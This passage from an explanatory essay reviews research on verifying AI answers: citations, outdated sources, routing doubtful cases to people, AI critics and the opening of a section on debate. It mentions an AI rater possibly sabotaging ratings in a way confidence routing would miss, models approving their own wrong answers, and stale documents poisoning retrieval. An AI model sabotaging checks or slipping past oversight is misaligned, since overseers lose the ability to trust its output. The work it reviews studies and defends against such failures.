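These rates aren't directly comparable, because a whole article will support more claims than a single quotation from it, and some judges require support for every detail while others accept the gist. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* used the same questions in 2024 and 2026. The quality of ChatGPT's sources improved over that time, but the share that fully supported its claims did not rise significantly.

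A bad reference is a good reason to doubt an answer. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* examined 88 of GPT-5's answers to orthopaedic exam questions and found fabricated or misrepresented references in half of the wrong answers, compared with 15.9% of the right ones. Good references are less reassuring, because the other half of the wrong answers had them too.

### Faster checking and more accurate checking

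A link to a forty-page guideline leaves the reader to find the right paragraph. Some designs instead tie each phrase or number to the exact place it came from. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called SymGen, for text based on tables. When the model describes a basketball game from its statistics, it writes the name of the table cell that holds a player's score in place of the score itself. A simple program then replaces that name with the cell's contents, such as 30. A reader who hovers over the 30 sees the cell.

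In SymGen, a program copies numbers from the data, so the model can't misquote them. The model can still choose the wrong cell or describe the right one falsely. For example, the sentence "revenue grew to £30 million" in a company report could link to a cell containing last year's revenue. In tests on basketball summaries, at least 99.5% of SymGen's links pointed to the right cell. Searching the table for a matching number afterwards got at most 46% right, since many cells contain the same number. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (Zewe, 2024) explains that the unlinked words also show readers which parts need more attention. The method needs structured data, such as a table, so it suits a valuation better than a treatment plan.

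Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen with 60 people recruited online. Each checked four game summaries against the statistics, two with links to the statistics and two without. Some summaries were correct. In the others, the researchers had redirected one link to a different cell with a value within 2 of the right one, so the summary might say a player scored 28 points instead of 30. With links, people took about 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error. But they were no better at finding the errors, and they felt 5% more confident in their answers.

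Faster checking can still improve accuracy when people are short of time. Suppose an accountant has an hour to check a long report and each figure takes three minutes, so she gets through 20. If each check takes 20% less time, she gets through 25, and if she is equally good at spotting a wrong figure, she finds a quarter more errors. But if she stops after the same 20 figures, she finishes 12 minutes early, the report contains the same errors, and she is slightly more confident in it.

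The links also speed up only the source check. Judging whether the report used the right measure of profit still takes the same expertise. Studies that measure how people feel about linked evidence can't settle whether it helps, because more trust is an improvement only if the answers are right. For instance, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations substantially more when the answer came as separate claims, each linked to a guideline.

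### When the source is out of date

An outdated source can support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues argue that no source truly can. Opening a blocked artery with a stent was the obvious treatment for stable angina (chest pain on exertion) until two large trials, COURAGE and ISCHEMIA, overturned the practice. An answer that recommends stenting and cites an older paper would pass the source check, and probably the reading check too, because the paper does recommend it.

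Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* explains why retrieval systems are prone to this mistake. Cosine similarity measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question. It doesn't account for the passage's date, the quality of the study, or whether a later trial refuted it. A practice that was standard for decades has many papers in its favour and, at first, few trials against it. Suppose a collection holds 40 papers that favour stenting and two trials that don't, all equally similar to the question, and the system picks ten of the 42 at random. The chance that it picks neither trial is (32/42) × (31/41), or about 58%. The model would then write a confident answer with ten genuine citations and no sign of a dispute.

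Models often follow outdated documents, even on questions they answer correctly without them. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice, law or software documentation had changed. They first asked models about each case without any documents, then supplied one outdated document and counted how many right answers became wrong. GPT-5.5 initially gave 83 right medical answers, and 74 of them became wrong.

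How often a model abandons a right answer after seeing an outdated document depends heavily on its instructions. Two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, abandoned 30% and 37% of their right answers when they were only shown the document, and 66% and 75% when the prompt told them to follow it. CORA's similar instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages makes answers easier to trace, but it also discourages the model from using newer knowledge that contradicts an old source.

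Ranking by date and study quality, as Sensible Medicine proposes, would move the two stenting trials to the top. The model's answer could then include the change in practice and the evidence on both sides. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simpler version that combined similarity with date, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the list.

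Ranking evidence by date alone could put a small, weak study from this year above a large trial from ten years ago. Weighting by study design should help with that. Filtering for agreement is riskier. *META-RAG* (2025), a method that re-ranks medical studies by their reliability, also removes evidence that is inconsistent with the rest. Unless it gives enough weight to quality, such a filter could discard an important study, such as the first good trial against an established treatment, which is bound to disagree with earlier evidence.

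A plain statement of when the old advice stopped applying helped models most. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document and dated the question either before or after the advice changed. The question's date alone made little difference. When the prompt also gave the date the advice lapsed, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and a large Llama model in at least 47.

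Readers may also need to know whether a cited source has been replaced. Sensible Medicine advises clinicians to be suspicious if a tool cites papers from 2011 and nothing from the last two years. But plenty of old advice is still correct, and a patient looking at a 2011 guideline can't tell whether it has been replaced. A label beside the citation could tell her, if someone keeps it up to date. Ahmed and colleagues tested such statements only on models, so it is unknown whether a label would change what readers accept.

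## Which cases should go to a human, and what should the human see?

Few people have time to follow every citation, so it would help to know which answers most need checking. *Routing by confidence* selects them using a confidence score for each of the AI's answers. The developer accepts answers that score above a threshold, and people decide the rest.

Sending cases to people raises overall accuracy only if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases, but it can help even if they are much less accurate on the rest. If people take over a share s of the cases, and they are right on a fraction h of those cases where the AI would have been right on a fraction a, overall accuracy changes by s × (h − a).

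Handing low-confidence cases to people improves accuracy only if the confidence score is lower where the AI is more often wrong. Ideally the score is *calibrated*, meaning that answers scored 80% are right about 80% of the time, because a developer can then compare it directly with people's accuracy. People and the AI also have to make different mistakes, since handing over the cases the AI gets wrong gains nothing if people get them wrong just as often.

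### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The researchers compared an AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with people recruited online who had no particular skill at the task.

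The AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program discarded the badly formatted attempts, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of attempts that reached it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 attempts ended in a verdict of "accurate", the sentence was rated "accurate" with 61% confidence. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

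The AI alone rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI.) Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a difference of 10.8 points. The AI's accuracy was 27 points below its overall level and the majority's only 9 points below its own, so their mistakes differed. The formula gives a gain of 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which matches the observed gain.

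That is about 30 more correct sentences. At the study's average pace, rating 280 sentences five or six times each takes about 60 hours, or about two hours of work per extra correct sentence.

Routing also missed more than half of the AI's errors. The percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. Of these, 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 were among the accepted ratings, which nobody would have checked. About one in 13 accepted ratings was wrong.

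Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates the measured gain a little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this by designing their rule in one experiment and testing it on new participants in another. Their AI, GPT-4o without internet access, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and was right 73.3% of the time. When people judged the statements the AI gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true, and saw its estimate for each, accuracy rose to 74.9%, again a gain of 1.6 points.

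The usefulness of a confidence score can depend on how it is obtained. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the words "true" and "false", then adjusted it to match how often such statements were true. When they later asked the same model to state a probability in its answer, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true (66%).

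### Evidence without the verdict

People who receive the doubtful cases could also use some help with them. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none, using separate groups of about 72 raters. These are the average scores of individual raters, without majority voting, for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
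|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but they also accepted many of its mistakes. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Of the nine kinds of help, only this one significantly raised overall accuracy.

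Showing the verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. Showing two AI write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts, a one-round version of debate, also made no clear difference, although raters had twice as much text to read as in any other group.

The quotations may have done no harm because an AI can quote the right evidence and still reach a wrong verdict. For example, it might find the right page about a drug and then misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly, but one who also sees the misreading may adopt it. The dermatology physicians who used CORA saw its citations attached to an answer, and they resisted wrong answers far less often when a citation seemed to support the answer.

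Every kind of help slowed the raters down, and quotations did so more than most, perhaps because raters opened the linked pages. The raters were paid by the hour, so they probably had less reason to hurry than a doctor between appointments, who might read the quotation and skip the page.

Once raters had more practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference. In a later round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still worked, with overall accuracy of 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations.

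Those last two figures make the study's best result harder to interpret. Routing reached 91.3% when people had quotations and 89.3% when they had no help, but practice may account for much of the difference. The 91.3% comes from a round open to people who had already practised, and the 89.3% comes from the first round. The table above is better evidence for quotations because its groups worked at the same time and had similar experience.

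An AI's opinion may be least useful on the cases that are routed to people, because a probability near 50% gives them little information. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing people the AI's probability for each routed statement added only 0.2 points compared with withholding it, a difference well within chance.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. Most cases were best left to either the radiologist alone or the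 AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to focus on what people are not already looking at.

### One display for doctors and patients?

The skin study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared four displays. Each showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, either alone or with one addition: a heat map of the image areas that influenced the diagnosis, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes one experiment in which 623 laypeople judged whether 12 skin marks were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or harmless moles. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right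 about ten of the 12.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations were the most persuasive, and the difference between them and heat maps or similar images was clearest when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor.

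Yet written explanations also had the best overall result, though their lead could be due to chance. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, they raise overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless trip to the doctor as equally bad. Most of the laypeople's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so it is little evidence of whether they would catch a cancer. The laypeople also scored only 75.8% with the AI's help, when copying its diagnosis every time would have scored 83.3%.

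The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, naming the disease in a photograph from a long list of possibilities. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Their accuracy held steady when the AI's advice was wrong, which Xu and colleagues take as resilience, but someone who starts at 11.5% has little accuracy to lose. The comparison with the more deferential medical students is fairer, because all 320 of them did the same task, and it suggests that expertise protects people from wrong advice.

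Physicians improved most with the diagnosis alone and least with the written explanation, but the 8-point difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. Among laypeople, they widened that gap when the AI was wrong.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers concluded one display will not suit everyone. They propose showing the public the AI's uncertainty, and perhaps similar images, instead of a written argument, and giving clinicians a short rationale, with more evidence when they disagree with the AI. They tested neither proposal, and because the two groups did different tasks, the study can't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from expertise.

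Choosing a display by job title would also go wrong, because a surgeon asking about kidney drugs is closer to a layperson than to a specialist. If everyone has to see the same display, the DeepMind results support showing people evidence they can read for themselves and holding back the AI's argument until they have formed a view. But a layperson can judge a quotation more easily than a photograph of a mole, so it is unclear whether this would work for skin. For a patient at home, it may be better to send the question to a doctor. Xu told Columbia University's biomedical informatics department that a good health AI should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely heavily on its answer.

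### Making people think first

Withholding the AI's answer until people have given their own is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a group of measures that interrupt quick acceptance. Medicine and aviation used such measures long before chatbots, including checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", when a doctor stops to consider what else could explain the symptoms.

Xu and colleagues had half of the participants answer first and then see the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was the same in both groups, but the share of people who were right only when the AI was right differed. Among physicians given written explanations, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Among laypeople it was about 8 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering first seems to protect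 people's independence, but each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so this is a crude measure of deference.

Asking people to argue against the AI may work better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it significantly less than people who saw ordinary explanations. But the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome, and people tend to switch off tools that annoy them. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing measures made automation bias worse or gave physicians "alert fatigue", where they stop reading warnings because they see so many.

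Highlighting doubtful passages takes less effort from people, because it slows them down only where an error is likely. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried this with 140 of the firm's research staff, who used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries of company profiles. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, orange highlighting marked statements that might be false, blue marked material the output had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources.

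*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that staff who saw all three colours caught more errors and omissions than staff who saw none, but took longer. Staff who saw only the warnings about errors and omissions also caught more than those who saw none, and did not take significantly longer. This makes sense, since marking text that is probably fine draws attention to passages that don't need fixing. Chakraborty is an Accenture executive, so the firm is reporting on its own experiment.

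Chakraborty also calls the highlighting tool hypothetical, so the experiment shows that people use highlights, but not that software can place them correctly. If a tool highlights the drug name in the junior doctor's answer and misses a wrong dose, she may check the name and trust the dose. Staff who saw highlights also showed little sign of having become more alert themselves, as they were no more likely than the others to say that they knew which errors to look for.

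### When checking isn't worth the effort

Jain and colleagues describe over-reliance on AI advice as often a rational trade-off between the time and effort of checking and its benefit, so people who accept advice without checking it are not necessarily lazy or gullible. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that a check would reveal the error, times the harm the error would do, outweighs the time and effort of the check.

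Routing changes how long a person has to work to catch each error. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches half of all errors. In the DeepMind study, 7.6% of the accepted ratings were wrong, so checking them would take about 130 minutes per error caught. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, where 39.5% of the AI's ratings were wrong, it would take about 25 minutes. It is therefore sensible to check the low-confidence ratings and skip the accepted ones, unless the stakes are as high as a wrong dose for an 82-year-old.

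Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. On this account, higher stakes should lead to more careful checking, and Jain and colleagues mention earlier research in which larger payments for accuracy reduced over-reliance. But offering their own raters double pay for getting at least 80% right did not reduce it. Unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still repeated its mistakes. Perhaps they thought they were checking the AI's work and found its reasoning convincing.

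People also overestimate their own ability. When participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the AI's probability for every statement and made all the decisions themselves, they scored 72.3%, slightly below the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI's answers. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Participants relied too little on the AI mainly because they thought too highly of their own research. Warning them that AI makes mistakes would probably have made them rely on it even less.

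### Why not let the AI decide everything?

In the DeepMind study, the AI was more accurate than people on the full set of sentences, even after they had practised (87.7% against 85.8% for the human majority vote). People who rated every sentence with the AI's help were still no more accurate than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues nevertheless give three reasons not to leave the rating entirely to the AI: people will still be better at some cases, AI systems need human input about human values, and an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings.

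Their data support the first reason, because routing beat the AI in both early and later rounds. But the AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the gain shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but the gain over using the AI alone would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the statements sent to people would be close calls, on which people barely beat the AI.

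That estimate assumes people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, which no one has yet tested. Flaws in the answer key are also making Sol's accuracy hard to measure. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol's true accuracy is probably above 86.4%.

People may keep an advantage for longer where they have information that the AI lacks. The radiologists' diagnoses improved when they could see the patient's history, which the AI had not used. The junior doctor may know that her patient has fallen twice this month, but this gives her an advantage only until someone enters it into the AI system.

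Fact-checking individual sentences can't settle the argument about values. A reader of a forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were right, and keep checking as people's values changed. That is a good reason to ask people sometimes, but not to have them rate every doubtful case.

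Sabotage is also untested here, and the routing rule could miss it. If an AI gave the same wrong verdict in all 50 attempts, deliberately or not, its confidence would be 100% and no person would see the sentence. Sending people a random sample of high-confidence answers too would expose some of these errors and show whether the scores were still calibrated.

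## Can a second AI find errors that the human would miss?

Routing by confidence identifies which answers need checking, but not what might be wrong with them. A *critic* is an AI system that looks for errors in an output and reports them. Critics find errors that people overlook, but they also approve many wrong answers and raise false alarms about right ones. Their results depend heavily on whether they have something reliable to compare the answer with.

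### Checking a note claim by claim

Critics for medical text usually split the text into separate claims, find evidence for each one, label each claim, and show the doubtful ones to the checker. Suppose the 82-year-old woman now takes a blood thinner and comes back for a check-up, and an AI system drafts this note from a recording of the visit: "Takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day for irregular heartbeat. Kidney function stable. No falls. Continue current dose."

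A language model first breaks the note into claims that make sense on their own. The first sentence contains two claims, because the dose could be wrong even if the reason for the drug is right. Software then searches the transcript for passages relevant to each claim, and a model compares the claim with those passages. It labels the claim *supported* if the passages establish it, *contradicted* if they rule it out, and *unknown* if they do neither.

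| Claim in the note | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat | She says it is for her heart rhythm | Supported |
| The dose is 5 mg twice a day | She reads "2.5 mg, twice daily" off the box | Contradicted |
| Her kidney function is stable | Nobody mentions her kidneys | Unknown |
| She has had no falls | Her daughter mentions two this month | Contradicted |
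| She should continue the current dose | The doctor tells her to carry on as she is | Supported |

The doctor sees three flags, each next to the relevant line of the transcript if there is one. She can resolve the flags about the dose and the falls in seconds. The claim about the kidneys may well be true, but she has to look up a blood test to find out.

The critic doesn't flag "Continue current dose" because the doctor did say it. But if the doctor doesn't correct the note, a colleague who follows it will double the dose. The critic can't tell from the transcript whether the woman should stay on the drug after two falls, because that is a medical question. It would have to search guidelines and trials, and like any other retrieval system, it could pick up outdated or only partly relevant evidence.

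Splitting the text can also create errors. A note might say to halve the dose if the woman's kidney function worsens. If the software extracts only "halve the dose", the critic will check advice that nobody gave. The critic will also miss anything the note leaves out if it checks only the note's claims. If the woman mentioned nosebleeds and the note doesn't, every claim in the note can still be true. To catch the omission, the critic also has to list the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note.

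### Finding more flaws and inventing more flaws

Earlier AI critics commented on an answer without following these fixed steps. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked unaided. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, though the researchers' tests suggested that even these models could recognise some flaws they didn't put into words.

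In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. They paid programmers to insert bugs into the code and describe them, so they knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

The researchers could adjust the balance between finding more real bugs and reporting fewer imaginary ones. CriticGPT produced many candidate criticisms of the same code, and software chose the one with the highest value of r + λn, where r is a reward model's score for the criticism, n is the number of passages it flags, and λ is a weight the researchers set. Raising λ favours longer lists of problems, which contain more real bugs but also more imaginary ones.

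People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. They therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which is easier in programming than in many other fields. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, but a patient who reads that her dose is too high has no similar way to check.

### When a model approves its own mistakes

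The simplest critic is the model that gave the answer, asked in a new conversation whether the answer is right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five collections, then saw each image and question again with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct.

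The models approved about 73% of their wrong answers, averaged across the five collections (the paper's text gives 71%). The same averages imply that they approved about 84% of their right answers. Approval was therefore very weak evidence that an answer was right.

General leniency doesn't fully explain this. Jin and colleagues also had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without revealing which model had produced them. After adjusting for some models being more lenient and some models' errors being easier to accept, they found that each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

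A model probably misses its own errors because the weakness that caused them also affects its checking. If it can't distinguish a tumour from a harmless shadow, it will misread the scan both when it answers the question and when it checks the answer. Models that worked on a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer still repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time.

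Using a different model to check the answer should help, but it may miss some of the same errors because developers train their models on much of the same public text. If thousands of old web pages recommend a stent for stable angina, the model that gives this advice and the model that checks it may both have learned it from those pages.

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, replaces the general question of whether an answer is right with a narrow question about the image. Suppose a model answers that a fracture is in the upper part of a bone, then approves that answer. MirageCheck has the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time it places the fracture in the lower part. The model then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as where along the bone the break lies. In a new conversation, without seeing either answer, it records what it sees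 in the image. Finally, the model decides which answer this observation supports, and MirageCheck withdraws the approval unless it supports the first answer.

With MirageCheck, the models approved 40% of their wrong answers instead of 73%, but they also approved only about 62% of their right answers, down from 84%. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. At the original rates, the critic would flag 27 wrong answers and about 144 right ones. With MirageCheck, it would flag 60 wrong answers and about 342 right ones. Roughly one flag in six or seven would be a real error either way, so MirageCheck would produce more flags without making each one more informative. Approval would be somewhat more reliable, with about 7% of approved answers wrong instead of 9%.

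On expert-level questions, the repaired critic distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. It was more useful for keeping models from making their answers worse when they revised their own work. Five rounds of ordinary self-correction lowered the models' average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, because they kept approving wrong answers and sometimes abandoned right ones. With MirageCheck, average accuracy was 41.3% after revision.

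Larger models may be better critics than these six, which have at most about 8 billion parameters each. Medical images also seem an especially hard case. In a smaller comparison, the models wrongly approved answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

### Critics built for one field

A critic has an easier task when it can compare one text with another. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that answers biomedical questions using research paper abstracts, then compares each claim in the answer with the abstract it cites. Supported claims appear in green, contradicted ones in red, and claims without a reference in grey. The critic is a small model trained only to label pairs of claims and abstracts. On 122 test pairs, it chose the right label 89% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4, a far larger general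 model from 2023.

The small model had an advantage because the test pairs came from the same collection as its training examples. When the team tested it on claims about COVID-19 from web searches, it labelled only 52% of them correctly, even after training on slightly more data. It recognised 27% of the contradictions and tended to label the rest "no evidence".

Contradictions are the errors a checker most needs to catch, and they can be subtle. One claim was that the most common side effects of the drug semaglutide affect the heart. The abstract contradicted this by reporting that the most common ones affect the stomach and bowels, but it didn't explicitly deny the claim. The critic missed the contradiction and found no evidence either way.

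Some facts can be checked without an AI model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices for a sworn expert witness in Germany. HAIMEDA uses fixed rules to extract dates, serial numbers and measurements from the draft and search for the same values in the source material. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but serial numbers must match exactly. It scores each ordinary sentence by its similarity to the source material, using shared words and embeddings.

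Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors in reports to test the system. The fixed rules caught 83% of the false values, and the similarity scores caught 72% of the false statements. Similarity is a weak test of truth, since "the pump failed before it was dropped" and "the pump failed after it was dropped" are almost the same sentence. The 17% of false values that the rules missed are more surprising, because comparing two serial numbers is trivial. However, the software first has to recognise them as serial numbers, and its patterns probably didn't cover every format. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many correct statements the expert would have to recheck.

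The expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. Reports took 30% less time overall with the system, mainly because the writing went twice as fast, but the final review took twice as long. Six reports from one person are weak evidence of the size of the saving, but they suggest that some of the time AI saves on writing goes into checking.

A critic can also decide whether an answer needs a stronger AI. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, had a small model write clinical notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. The critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the claims in each note with the transcript, looked for missing important facts, and checked that the information was in the right section. The small model had up to three attempts to write an acceptable note, using the critic's comments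 to revise it. If it failed, the conversation went to GPT-4.1.

The critic accepted 188 of the small model's notes, and the other 62 conversations went to GPT-4.1. With this combination, the critic accepted notes for 249 of the 250 conversations (99.6%). When GPT-4.1 wrote all the notes, the critic accepted 246 (98.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the other four conversations had no accepted note because the GPT-4.1 provider's content filter blocked conversations about trauma and self-harm, which the small model handled.

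These percentages come from the critic's own verdicts, and Fatehi and colleagues didn't have clinicians judge the notes. The critic accepted only 32% of the reference notes that came with the conversations, mostly because they were less complete than it required. When the small model revised its notes, the critic's completeness score rose in 176 of 183 cases, but in 165 the wording moved further from the reference note. The revisions may have added useful facts, or only detail that raised the critic's score.

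The critic also found serious unsupported claims in nine of the reference notes, which were supposed to be the standard. One note included a drug that didn't appear anywhere in the conversation.

Checking cost much more than writing. When GPT-4.1 wrote every note, the critic accounted for 91% of the cost. The combined system needed more rounds of checking and cost about 20 cents a note, compared with 12 cents for GPT-4.1 alone. Its advantage was that it wrote three quarters of the notes without an outside model, although the transcripts still went to one for checking.

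### A critic for doctors who already use AI

In late 2026, MDCalc, known for its online medical calculators, launched a critic called CrossCover that works with other companies' AI tools. Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, explains that CrossCover removes details that could identify the patient before a doctor's question goes out. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the AI's answer with established medical evidence to catch made-up guidance. Yesil gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a doctor can't tell how much to trust an answer with no flags. Yesil also notes that CrossCover depends on the quality of the databases it searches.

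Even if a checker caught made-up guidance, AI systems would often still present weak and strong evidence in the same confident tone. Walker describes this problem in *Medicine Was Never Clean*, on MDCalc's blog, noting that doctors are used to uncertainty they can see, such as a borderline blood test or a cautiously worded X-ray report. Walker wants each answer to make clear what it is based on, how strong that evidence is and where it doesn't apply.

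### Who checks the critic?

When a second AI critiques an answer, the human checker has to judge the critique too. If she couldn't tell whether the answer was right, she may not be able to tell whether the critique is right either. Adding a third AI to check the second leaves the same problem, because she would then have to judge the third AI's output.

More critics help if they miss different errors. If two critics each catch 70% of errors, only 9% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, compared with 30% when they miss exactly the same ones. This is a good reason to use a critic from a different developer, as Fatehi and colleagues did, or to have two AIs argue before a judge. But we can't infer much about how independent critics are from how many there are.

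Where fixed rules apply, they can remove the need for another AI to check the first one's work, because a person can inspect a rule and know what it will do. Rules work for comparing serial numbers and checking dates, totals and dose limits, but not for deciding whether the patients in a trial resemble the one in the clinic.

Flags that are easy to confirm are probably the best option for most checkers. A doctor who sees "5 mg" flagged next to "2.5 mg" doesn't have to trust the second AI or know how it works. If the flag is a false alarm, she loses a few seconds. A flag that says "this drug may be unsuitable for this patient" is much less useful to non-experts, because confirming it takes the knowledge they lack.

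However, she can only confirm the errors that the critic reports, and as with highlighting, she may check unflagged text less carefully. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that they didn't test whether HAIMEDA had this effect. Developers can measure how many errors a critic misses by giving it texts with known errors, but these texts have to resemble the ones it will check in use. VerifAI's critic recognised 21 of 27 contradictions in the kind of material it was trained on, but fewer than three in ten of those in the claims about COVID-19.

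## Do non-experts judge better after two AIs argue?

When a critic reports an error, the AI that wrote the answer usually cannot reply. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and can criticize each other's arguments. A less capable judge, here the checker, then decides between them. Non-experts judge somewhat better after reading a debate, but in a 2026 experiment they still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten.

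### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AIs take turns arguing opposite sides of a question, and each can respond to everything written so far. After a fixed number of turns, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

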